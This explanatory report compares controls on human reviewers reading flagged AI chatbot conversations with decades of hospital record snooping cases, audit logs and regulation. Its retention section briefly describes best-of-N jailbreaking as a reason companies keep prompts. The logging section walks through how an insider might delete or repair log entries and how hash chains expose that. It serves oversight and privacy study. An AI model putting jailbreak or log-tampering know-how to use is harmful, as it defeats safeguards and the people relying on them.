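# Controlling and auditing human reviewer access to flagged AI conversations: lessons from hospital records

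## What is human review of flagged AI conversations, and why compare it with hospital records?

In human review of flagged AI conversations, an automated system or a user report flags a chat that may be harmful or against the AI company's rules. An employee or contractor of the company, called a reviewer, then reads the chat and decides what to do about it. These chats can be very private. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* begins with a woman named Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

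Reviewers need access to the chats to do this work, but the same access lets them read chats out of curiosity or spite. Snooping means using permitted access to open a person's record or conversation without a work reason. Hospitals have dealt with it for decades. Many of their staff can open a patient's file, and some open files without a work reason. The computer system logs each opening, so researchers have had years of logs to study, and regulators have had years to write rules about snooping. Review of AI conversations is too new to have a comparable literature, which is the main reason to look at hospitals first.

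### From flag to outcome

Suppose a man spends several evenings writing to ChatGPT about a former colleague. He begins with complaints and ends by asking what time the colleague's office empties. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps such a conversation would go through.

OpenAI first screens conversations with software: classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A flag can also start with a user report or an outside notice, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic similarly uses classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It can run several at once during a conversation, each for a different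 kind of harm.

At OpenAI, a trained reviewer then assesses the flag, considering the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI's reason is that software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The man with the grievance may be planning an ambush or working on a novel, and a reviewer would learn which from his earlier conversations.

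If it is a novel, the reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, and nothing further happens. If the man has broken a rule, OpenAI may warn him or limit what his account can do. For a serious breach it bans him, which can mean disabling the account, banning any others he has and trying to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.

Staff investigate a limited number of cases further, assessing the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts on the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, means and time. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026.

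A separate process notifies parents who have linked their accounts to their teenager's. The automated system and trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets an alert with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, and cannot read the chats. OpenAI has also treated self-harm differently from threats to others when deciding whether to involve the police. In an earlier statement, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*, it said it was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

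### Three reasons for reading a chat

Besides reviewing conversations for safety, staff read what users write to improve the model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticize the chatbot's replies. One aim was to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand but concedes that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. In Europe, this practice raises a question about notifying users. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) pointed to a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company that collects the data must tell users.

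The third reason is customer support, since an employee may need to look at a conversation when someone reports a fault or disputes a charge. The companies have explained little about this. OpenAI mentions its support desk on its moderation page only as a place to send an appeal, and does not describe there what support staff can open.

The three kinds of reading require different knowledge of the user. A contractor who rates replies is judging the AI and doesn't need to know who wrote the question. A support agent normally looks because the user asked for help. A safety reviewer is judging the user, usually without the user's invitation, and the decision can lead to a ban or a call to the police only if it is tied to a particular account. Hiding the user's name therefore protects people less in safety review than in rating. The comparison with hospitals is about safety review.

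### How much reading goes on

The closest public proxy for scale is the number of accounts that companies ban. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026) and 11.4 million from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
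| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that overturned the ban | 1,700 | 42,000 |

Appeals rose in proportion to bans, at about 3.5 appeals per hundred bans, but the share that succeeded rose from about 3% in the first period to nearly 11% in the second. Either more of the bans were mistaken or Anthropic became more willing to reverse them, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

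None of these numbers is a count of conversations that a person read. Anthropic can, for instance, ban an account for using Claude from an unsupported country without anyone reading a chat. Software can also find much of the material. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching. But a reviewer may also read a long conversation and find nothing wrong, and the ban figures would not include that review. The number of conversations read could therefore be far below the number of bans or, in principle, above it.

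Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives that number on its transparency pages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives other counts for the first half of 2026, including 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. EU law also requires reporting on content moderation. The cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 report under the Digital Services Act lists what the law asks for: actions taken on government orders, user notices and complaints, and the use of automated tools and human moderation resources. The list has no separate item for conversations read by staff. OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but as Rijo noted, it has not committed to particular metrics.

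### The hospital record and its log

An electronic health record is a hospital's computer file of a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and history. American clinicians widely adopted these records after the HITECH Act of 2009 (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*). Whenever someone uses a record, the system automatically adds an entry to an access log, also called an audit log. Each entry usually lists the time, the user, the patient and the action.

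*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample from a log of health record use. At 2:14 a.m., health care worker A saves data to patient 1's flowsheet, the running table of measurements. Over the next eight minutes, the same worker looks through the patient's past encounters, other orders, history and medications, and copies some flowsheet data forward. The log records the time of each step to the second, but it has no field for why worker A was in the record.

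Hospital access logs are very large. Li and colleagues examined four months of logs from the newborn intensive care unit at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 2.8 million actions on the records of 382 patients, or more than 7,000 per infant. Those actions came from 3,303 of the system's roughly 22,000 users.

Many people handle the same few records because hospital care is collective and hard to predict. Li and colleagues give the example of a respiratory therapist who notes that a patient needs more oxygen while a nurse enters vital signs showing rapid breathing. A physician then reads both entries and prescribes a diuretic. The three may never have spoken, and a manager listing permitted readers that morning might have left one of them out. Hospitals therefore commonly use role-based access control, which grants permission by job rather than by case. In a broadly configured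 system, a nurse can open the records of patients the nurse will never treat.

US law adds further duties. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, dates from 2003 and binds health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It ordinarily doesn't cover an AI company reading consumers' chats. The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the government's online text of part of the rule, requires organizations to limit access to people with granted rights, give every user a unique name or number, and have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system containing electronic health information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.308 Administrative safeguards* (2021) also requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly and to discipline staff who break the organization's security policies.

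Some measures in the rule are only "addressable", meaning an organization can decline them if it documents why they would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable. Log review is mandatory, but the rule leaves the details open. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, acknowledged in *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) that it does not specify what information to collect from a log or how often to review the reports. Each organization decides this based on its own risks and technology, so the four fields are a convention of record software, not a requirement of the rule. Role-based access is not compulsory either. HHS named it in the proposed rule, alongside access based on context or on the individual user, but the final rule required only unique user identification and an emergency access procedure for access control,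 according to the official commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*.

A stricter Security Rule has been pending since January 2025. HHS moved the expected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in November 2026, and makers of record software were still objecting that some of its technical standards were vague (EHR Association, *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026).

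### The two settings side by side

In both hospitals and AI conversation review, the person who might snoop is an insider with a working password and usually a good reason to use it, though the surrounding circumstances differ.

| | Hospital record | Flagged AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Often thousands; Li and colleagues found 3,303 workers active in one unit's records | Far fewer, as far as is known; OpenAI spoke of "a small team" in the statement that TechNadu quoted |
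| How work is assigned | By role and shift; staff look up patients as care requires | A flag sends the conversation to review |
| Urgency | Often a matter of minutes | Varies; a breach of the rules can usually wait, an imminent threat cannot |
| Who the subject is | A patient who came for care, and who may be the reader's colleague, neighbor or relative | A user under some suspicion, usually a stranger to the reviewer |
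| Whether the subject knows | Expects staff to read the record, but seldom knows which staff | May not expect a human reader; may learn of one only through a warning or a ban |

The last row is partly inferred. Someone who works with ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations, but that person was talking about rating answers, and nobody has shown that users are equally unaware of safety review. OpenAI's practice after a review is clearer. It "may" notify a user when it takes action against an account, but it describes no notice to a user when a reviewer reads a flagged conversation and dismisses the flag.

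The most fundamental difference is probably that safety reviewers are assigned what they read. A nurse may open the chart of a patient on another ward because of a phone call or hallway conversation that nobody recorded, and the log entry would look the same if the nurse were curious about a neighbor. A safety reviewer's reason is normally recorded in the company's systems before the reviewer starts reading, because the flag comes first. But the flag may concern one message, while the reviewer has to look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, and must judge how far back to read.

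## Who can read a flagged conversation today, and under what controls?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all let people read flagged conversations, but they differ widely in how much they publish about who the readers are and what limits their access. Microsoft describes the strictest procedure for each individual reading. Google is the most open about using outside firms. OpenAI promises to log all access to ordinary users' content. Anthropic has published the most about its access log, though mainly for business customers.

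### Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, and monitors their use for abuse. Software looks for suspicious requests and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and responses. Other software, including language models, normally reviews the sample, and people review it when necessary.

According to Microsoft's privacy documentation for these models, human reviewers must be authorized Microsoft employees using a Secure Access Workstation, a locked-down computer reserved for sensitive tasks. They look up each exchange with the model by its request ID. A team manager approves the access through a just-in-time system, which grants permission for one task and a limited time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there. Reviewers have the narrow job of confirming or correcting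 the software's classification under set guidelines, as Microsoft explains in its description of abuse monitoring.

The request ID is probably the best of these protections against snooping. A nurse curious about an ex-partner can usually search patient records by name, but a Microsoft reviewer can't find a conversation with only a name. The manager's approval is harder to judge, because managers who approve requests from their own team all day may stop reading them closely, and Microsoft gives no figures there for how often they refuse.

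Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells ordinary users of the Gemini chatbot that people, including trained reviewers at outside service providers, review some chats. They do this to improve the model, keep the service safe, and deal with violations of Google's terms. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to the providers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

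If a Gemini user turns off the Keep activity setting, Google keeps future chats with the account for 72 hours and stops using them to improve its models, unless the user submits feedback. Google may still have people read these chats for safety. It does not state in the notice who approves a reading, what equipment reviewers use or whether it logs what they open.

Google disconnects chats from accounts, but it must be able to trace a chat back to its account if it wants to suspend the user, and it does not explain who can do that. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, described the same arrangement more openly. Under that policy, the company separated flagged content from user IDs when it trained its safety models, but could link the two again to enforce its rules.

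OpenAI makes its clearest commitment in a help article on consumer services. It says it limits access to user content to authorized personnel with a need to know, trains them in security and privacy first, and monitors and logs all access. Permitted reasons for access include user support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. On its moderation page, OpenAI writes only that "our team" may review flagged content, without saying who approves a review, what equipment the team uses or how long it keeps a flagged chat.

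Outside firms may read conversations at OpenAI too. In the Korean edition of its privacy policy, OpenAI (2025) lists providers of "support and safety monitoring services" among the vendors that may receive personal data. These vendors might read chats or might supply software. Usercentrics, a company that makes privacy-consent tools, reports that contractors bound by confidentiality may in some cases read conversations to identify misuse. This applies to conversations from ChatGPT Team (a plan for small businesses) and the API (the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models). It also reports that only authorized employees can access ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, and only to resolve incidents, recover conversations with the customer's permission or comply with the law.

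### Anthropic's policy of June 2026

Anthropic wrote its most detailed rules for reviewers when it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable systems on June 9, 2026. Under this arrangement, which some business customers had, the AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic calls these systems Mythos-class models. The first two, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards.

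Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a new rule under which Anthropic would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days, on every platform that offered the models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Software that examines each request and then discards it could miss the pattern.

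In exchange, Anthropic set limits on its own staff:

- Employees could not access a conversation unless it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.
- Only a small set of approved reviewers could do the reading.
- The reviewers' software prevented export, copying and downloading.
- Every access went into a "tamper-proof" log that reviewers could not suppress or modify.
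- Anthropic deleted the data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

The block on export limits how far a private conversation can spread, because a reviewer cannot forward the transcript. The reviewer could still photograph the screen or repeat what they remember. The promise about the log covers only reviewers, and Anthropic does not say in the policy whether the engineers who run the log could change it. It also does not say who approves the reviewers, whether someone approves each reading, or whether any reviewers are contractors.

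Anthropic published a technical white paper alongside the policy, covering threats to the retained data and the privacy controls around it. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) gives the paper's title as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Lutkus, a lawyer and digital forensics specialist, noted that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access, and asked whether it had tracked such access before. The word "instituted" is weak evidence that it had not, but a customer with duties of confidentiality would want an answer.

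Anthropic has changed its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) since June. By late July, it had removed the words about export, copying and downloading, changed "potential serious harm" to "potential harm", and made a flag only an example of what could open the "controlled access path" to a conversation. It had also widened the exception to deletion from data in a safety investigation to any data that the automated systems had flagged. By late October, it had also dropped the link to the white paper. The reviewers' software may still block export, but Anthropic no longer says so in the policy.

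The conversations that people are most likely to read could always be kept longer than 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention policy*, in the listing for its Slack app, allows the company to keep prompts and responses for up to two years if a classifier flags a prompt as a violation, and to keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. The same two-year maximum can apply to flagged content from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

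That article also reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the June rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic later relaxed the rule for some customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that needs no review by Anthropic employees. In November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

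The table compares the rules that the four companies set out in these documents.

| | Microsoft (Azure) | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read | Authorized employees | Reviewers at Google and its service providers | Authorized personnel who need to know | A small set of approved reviewers |
| Who approves a reading | A team manager | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
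| Equipment | Secure Access Workstation | Not stated | Not stated | Software that blocks export and copying (June wording, since removed) |
| How long the company keeps the content | No period in the privacy documentation | Up to three years after review | No period on the moderation page | 30 days for Mythos-class models; up to two years if flagged |
| Contractors | No | Yes | In some cases, according to Usercentrics | Not stated |
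| Log of readings | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes, for Mythos-class models |

American hospitals must both record and examine activity in their systems. Of the four AI companies, only OpenAI mentions anything like examining activity. It promises to "monitor and log" access but does not describe how it monitors. Anthropic states that it records every access to the retained data but does not say who checks the record or how often.

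### What Access Transparency reports to customers

Some of Anthropic's business customers can do part of that checking themselves. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that notifies an organization when Anthropic's staff view its content. Eligible customers have to request it. Once Anthropic has enabled it, the internal tools that can reach the customer's content record an event each time a person views some of it, and the event appears in the customer's activity feed within two business days.

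In a sample event from Anthropic's documentation, someone in the Safeguards department viewed a message at 17:12:06 UTC on June 8, 2026, and the system recorded the event about three seconds later. The event contains the message ID, the customer's organization ID, a reason code for a safety review and the event's position in a log. The field for the employee's email address is always empty because Anthropic does not disclose which employee viewed the message. A customer that has saved its message IDs can find out which application or worker sent the prompt.

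There are two reason codes for viewing content, one for a safety or usage-policy investigation and one for an incident affecting the customer. Two more codes apply when Anthropic preserves content beyond the normal period, either to investigate a policy violation or as evidence for a child-safety report. In an earlier version, from June, Anthropic stated that preservation always followed a human review. Automated systems can now start it too, and the customer receives an event in either case.

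These codes reveal little about an individual reading. Every reading by a safety reviewer can carry the same code, and the event has no field for the flag or case that prompted it. A customer that receives 30 safety-review events can't tell from them whether Anthropic is conducting one investigation or 30. Google Cloud provides more detail in the log it gives organizations, also called Access Transparency, which records manual, targeted access to their data. In September 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, the log gained an ID for the incident behind each access, so all the accesses for one support case share a number.

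Anthropic's service covers prompts and responses sent through its API, Claude Code with an API key, or its platform on Amazon's cloud. It does not cover any consumer plan, Claude Enterprise seats, Claude for Work, stored files or batch jobs. It also excludes Claude models used through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, although the June retention rule applied there too.

Classifiers and other software can process a customer's content without generating a viewing event. An empty feed means, in Anthropic's words, that "no human at Anthropic has viewed your content", but Anthropic does not guarantee this for content the customer sent before enrolling. The service only reports what staff have opened and does not limit what they may open.

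### How a tamper-evident log exposes a deletion

A record of access is of little use if the person who snooped, or a colleague with more privileges, can erase the entry. Anthropic calls its internal log "tamper-proof" in the retention policy, but calls the events "tamper-evident" in the Access Transparency documentation. The second term is more accurate, because cryptography can make a deletion detectable but can't stop whoever controls a computer from deleting its files.

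The method depends on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find different data that produces it. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a chain.

A toy hash is enough to show the steps. For each entry, it multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the number of the message the reviewer opened, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 00.

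| Entry | Message opened | Hash of the entry before | Calculation | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 12 |
| 2 | 958 | 12 | 7 × 12 + 958 = 1042 | 42 |
| 3 | 331 | 42 | 7 × 42 + 331 = 625 | 25 |

After the third entry, the company writes a statement that the log has three entries and that the latest hash is 25. The company signs the statement with a secret digital key, so that it cannot later deny writing it, and sends it to the customer, who saves a copy.

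Suppose message 958 belonged to a reviewer's former partner, and the reviewer deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains the hash 42, but the entry now before it has the hash 12, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break.

A more careful insider would repair the chain by changing entry 3 to carry 12. The hash of entry 3 then becomes 7 × 12 + 331 = 415, or 15 after dropping the first digit. The chain is consistent again, but the customer's signed statement has three entries and a final hash of 25, while the log has two entries and a final hash of 15. Even if the insider gets the company to sign the new version, the customer will hold two signed statements that cannot both be true of an honest log.

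The example's two-digit hash would miss about one alteration in a hundred, so real systems use hashes far too long for an altered entry to match by chance or by trial and error. They also calculate the hash from the whole entry, including the time and the reason, so changing the stated reason later would break the chain.

Large logs usually replace the simple chain with a Merkle tree. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash at the top depends on every entry. The tree allows two checks (API Evangelist, 2026). An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. Both proofs are short. In a tree with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes.

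Anthropic has begun offering both proofs for Access Transparency. Each participating organization gets its own signed log, still in beta, and can check the proofs on its own computers. The proofs cover only events recorded after Anthropic created that log.

This works only if the customer saves the signed statements, because otherwise it has nothing to compare with a rewritten log. Someone at Anthropic could also, in principle, remove an event before the customer receives a statement that covers it, and the customer would then have nothing that contradicts the new log.

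A log operator could also show different versions to different readers. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda defines a transparency log as "globally consistent", meaning that it protects against this. Some systems do so with witnesses, outside parties that independently check that the log only grows, according to the conference slides *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026). Anthropic's description of the service does not mention witnesses. Witnesses matter less when one customer reads its own log, but they would help an auditor or a court that later received a copy from Anthropic to confirm that the customer had seen the same one.

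### What the log cannot show

Anthropic's log contains only events from the internal tools that the company has set up to generate them. If an engineer could read the same data through a database query or a backup that generated no event, the log would still pass every check, but the customer would see no sign of that access.

Customers who manage their own encryption keys have a partial check on this. Anthropic would need the key to decrypt their content, and their cloud provider keeps a separate log of when Anthropic uses it. But Anthropic's systems hold keys in memory for short periods, so reading a conversation does not necessarily add an entry to that log. A customer might notice an unusual burst of key use but could easily miss the reading of a single conversation.

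A false reason is just as hard to detect. If a reviewer opens a stranger's conversation out of curiosity and the system records it as a safety review, the log will preserve that reason and the proofs will confirm that nobody has altered it since. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes the checks that the operator is running the log correctly from the check that the entries themselves are not evidence of malicious activity. It warns that people easily skip one of the checks and believe they have verified everything.

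A customer can try to make that further check for Anthropic's log by looking at the messages reviewers opened, but the logged event does not identify the flag. If a reviewer opened a request to reword a lunch invitation, for example, the customer may not be able to tell whether the reviewer needed it as context for a later message that set off a flag.

Hospital logs aren't enough to settle such questions either. Anthropic could settle them internally if its system automatically attached the flag to each reading, but it has not said whether the system does this.

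### Organizations get more protection than consumers

Suppose the man who wrote to ChatGPT about his former colleague had written to Claude on a Pro plan instead. He would receive no Access Transparency event if a reviewer read the conversation, because consumer plans are not eligible. Anthropic's June promises about approved reviewers and the log would not clearly apply to him either. The company said consumer plans were unaffected and limited the rest of the policy, including those promises, to organizations with zero data retention. It may well use the same reviewers and software for everyone, but it did not commit to that in the policy.

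OpenAI's promise to log all access covers consumers, which makes it the broadest such commitment of the four. But users don't receive the log, so they have to trust OpenAI to check it for misuse.

Some organizations can avoid human review. Microsoft lets approved customers use "modified abuse monitoring", under which it does not store prompts for human review and its employees do not read them. Software may still check the traffic, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved businesses and says its staff cannot see their conversations except where federal law requires it. Gemini users have no equivalent choice, because turning off the "Keep activity" setting does not turn off safety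 review.

Controls offered to organizations do not necessarily protect the people who type the prompts. If a clinic builds a chatbot on Azure, the clinic decides whether to apply for modified monitoring, and its patients may never hear of the option. Anthropic does not offer Access Transparency to companies that provide Claude to their own end users, so a counseling app built on Claude could not enable it, even though its users might disclose as much as any patient.

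Some of this has practical reasons. A bank has a security team that can read a feed of events, while few individuals would want such a feed. Telling people that their chats had been read could also warn someone who is planning violence, although telling an organization might likewise warn a dishonest employee. But bargaining power probably matters as well. Anthropic changed its approach after talking to more than 100 business customers, many of which had objected to the 30-day rule. They included every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Consumers' chats were already being retained when that rule arrived, and consumers had no contract to renegotiate.

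### Stated policies and tested controls

Most of what the four companies have published about reviewers is stated policy, describing what staff may do and what the software prevents, which outsiders can't check. A control is tested when someone has tried to get around it and the result has been reported. To test the June policy, an outside examiner could use a reviewer's account to try to copy a conversation, open one that nobody had flagged, and delete the record of having done so.

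There appears to be no published test of this kind for flag review at any of the four. OpenAI comes closest to outside scrutiny in general. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions regular infrastructure audits by independent third parties, including simulated attacks, and lists several security standards. One is SOC 2 Type 2, for which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These can include controls on staff access. The page is about business products, and OpenAI does not state there whether the auditors examined how its reviewers open flagged chats. Anthropic says that its security program "is tested regularly", without saying by whom or whether the tests include reviewers.

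Customers can check a few of the claims themselves. An Azure customer with modified monitoring can look up the ContentLogging setting, which is "false" when Microsoft is not storing prompts for review. This confirms that Microsoft has processed the customer's request, but the value comes from Microsoft's own system. Anthropic's signed log gives stronger evidence on a narrower point, because a customer who has saved the earlier statements can detect a deleted entry without trusting Anthropic. Neither check can show that every reading went through the controls.

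The newer designs have the same gap. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing are meant to detect misuse without staff reading the prompts, but neither company had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* examined the systems.

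## Who snoops, and how are they discovered?

Almost every kind of hospital employee, including doctors, nurses, clerks and security guards, has opened records without a work reason. In most public cases, many employees looked at the records of one patient who was famous or in the news. Snooping on ordinary patients draws less attention and is harder to find, so the public cases probably don't represent snooping as a whole.

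### Celebrity patients

Between 2005 and 2009, UCLA's hospitals repeatedly caught and fired employees for looking at the records of dozens of celebrities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities’ privacy* (2011). The patients included the singer Britney Spears, the actress Farrah Fawcett and Maria Shriver, then California's first lady. The television station 6abc reported that UCLA fired, suspended or warned 165 people, from doctors to orderlies.

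One administrative specialist allegedly sold information about Fawcett to the National Enquirer, a tabloid. UCLA fired her in 2007. She pleaded guilty to a felony charge of violating medical privacy laws for commercial purposes but died before she was sentenced.

After two celebrity patients at UCLA complained to HHS, investigators found that unauthorized employees had also repeatedly looked at the records of "numerous other" patients, according to HHS's *UCLA Health System Settle Potential Violations*. In 2011 UCLA agreed to pay $865,500, retrain its staff and accept an independent monitor for three years. The snooping had continued after the Los Angeles Times exposed it in 2008. California later fined one of the hospitals $95,000 over breaches in 2009, which the newspaper's sources said involved Michael Jackson's records.

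Nadya Suleman became famous in January 2009, when she gave birth to octuplets at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Bellflower, California. By April the hospital had fired 15 workers and disciplined eight others for opening her records without permission, according to *Kaiser employees caught snooping at medical records of octuplets' mom* (2009). The workers came from various departments, and two were physicians. Four more people later lost their jobs.

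Hospital officials saw no sign that anyone had leaked new information about Suleman. Her lawyer suspected that the employees wanted to identify the sperm donor, according to 6abc, although the records did not contain his name. California fined the hospital $250,000, the maximum under a new state law. Two months later it fined the hospital another $187,500 because eight employees had compromised the privacy of four patients, according to the law firm Hunton's *California medical facility fined twice in two months for patient privacy violations*.

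In the London Clinic case, the only known culprit was seeking money. Catherine, Princess of Wales, had abdominal surgery at this private hospital in January 2024. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ended a criminal investigation into a breach there. It gave a former healthcare professional a formal caution, a warning in place of prosecution, for misusing medical information and offering to disclose it for financial gain (ICO, 2026). The regulator did not name the patient, but press reports, including one in The Jerusalem Post and *Health worker cautioned after Kate's medical records offered for financial gain* (Reynolds and Elston), linked the case to the princess.

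### Patients in the news

On June 13, 2023, an attacker in Nottingham, England, killed Ian Coates, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Barnaby Webber and injured three other people. The city's main hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals) later identified 98 people who had opened the records of the three who died. It judged that 50 had a legitimate reason and formally investigated the other 48, according to the *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026), by the trust's medical director.

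Each person's manager first asked them why they had opened the record. A panel then compared the answers with shift patterns and with lists of the staff who had cared for the victims. A barrister later reviewed the 50 cases that the trust had accepted as legitimate and found no reason to reopen any. The formal investigations had cleared nine of the other 48 people by February 2026.

Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust reported in *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* that the first disciplinary hearings ended with 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings. The investigations covered doctors, nurses, other registered professionals and clerical staff. Carter (2026) reported in *Nottingham University Hospitals dismisses 15 over records access* that the trust had dismissed 15 people by mid-October 2026.

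These employees risked their careers to see very little. The hospital's contact with the three who died was brief and produced little information. The only photograph in the victims' records showed a bruise.

More British cases became public in 2026:

- About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026).
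- A trust in the east of England suspended 10 employees or removed them from duty over the records of Noah Woods, a three-year-old who had died, according to The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026).
- In Bristol, at least five staff may have opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager whose death in 2016 led to mandatory training across the health service. Two nurses and a nursing student were under formal investigation in September, Dean (2026) reported in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records*, and a doctor who had left the trust had self-referred to the medical regulator.

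### Ordinary patients

At Yakima Valley Memorial, a community hospital in Washington State, 23 security guards in the emergency department used their own logins to open patients' records, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*. They opened 419 records, about 18 per guard, which is too many for most of the patients to have been celebrities or acquaintances. In June 2023, HHS announced that the hospital had agreed to pay $240,000 and update its policies and training.

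A hospital that monitors every patient's record can find many more cases than this. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of warning emails at a large American academic medical center. Over seven months, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees, about two new people a day, for opening the records of patients they were not treating. All were professional medical staff. The center later verified that none of this access was related to work or authorized by the patient.

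### Why they look

*The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), by the National Data Guardian, names curiosity, concern and malign intent as possible motives for snooping. The Guardian is an official who champions the confidentiality of health and care records in England. Her office interviewed people who handle these incidents but did not count cases by motive. There appear to be no good figures anywhere on how common each motive is, but the cases give some clues.

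Most of the people caught in the public cases were probably curious about famous or newsworthy patients. One such patient can attract dozens of employees, so a few cases account for many of the people caught. Looking up an ex-husband usually involves only one employee, and such cases seldom make the news.

The medical center's data suggest that snooping employees are often interested in a particular person. The system recorded 326 further violations by employees who received no warning email, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. People browsing at random would rarely return to the same record. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether these patients were, for example, relatives, coworkers, former partners or celebrities. In *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), the ICO, the British regulator, lists staff looking up people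 they know among the kinds of incident that health organizations had reported that year.

Concern is harder to judge than curiosity. A nurse might check whether a patient she handed over to another ward survived the night, and see this as part of caring for him. The Nottingham barrister found one case in which staff had opened a victim's record for teaching. He concluded that they had acted in good faith, but the trust told the team that clinicians should not use the records of patients they had not treated for this purpose.

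Only two of these cases, at UCLA and the London Clinic, involve a sale, and both apparently involved a world-famous patient. That may be because a celebrity's record has obvious buyers, or because a leak to a tabloid is easy to notice. An employee who wanted names and birth dates for identity fraud could use anyone's record, and the victims might never connect the fraud to the hospital.

### How common it is

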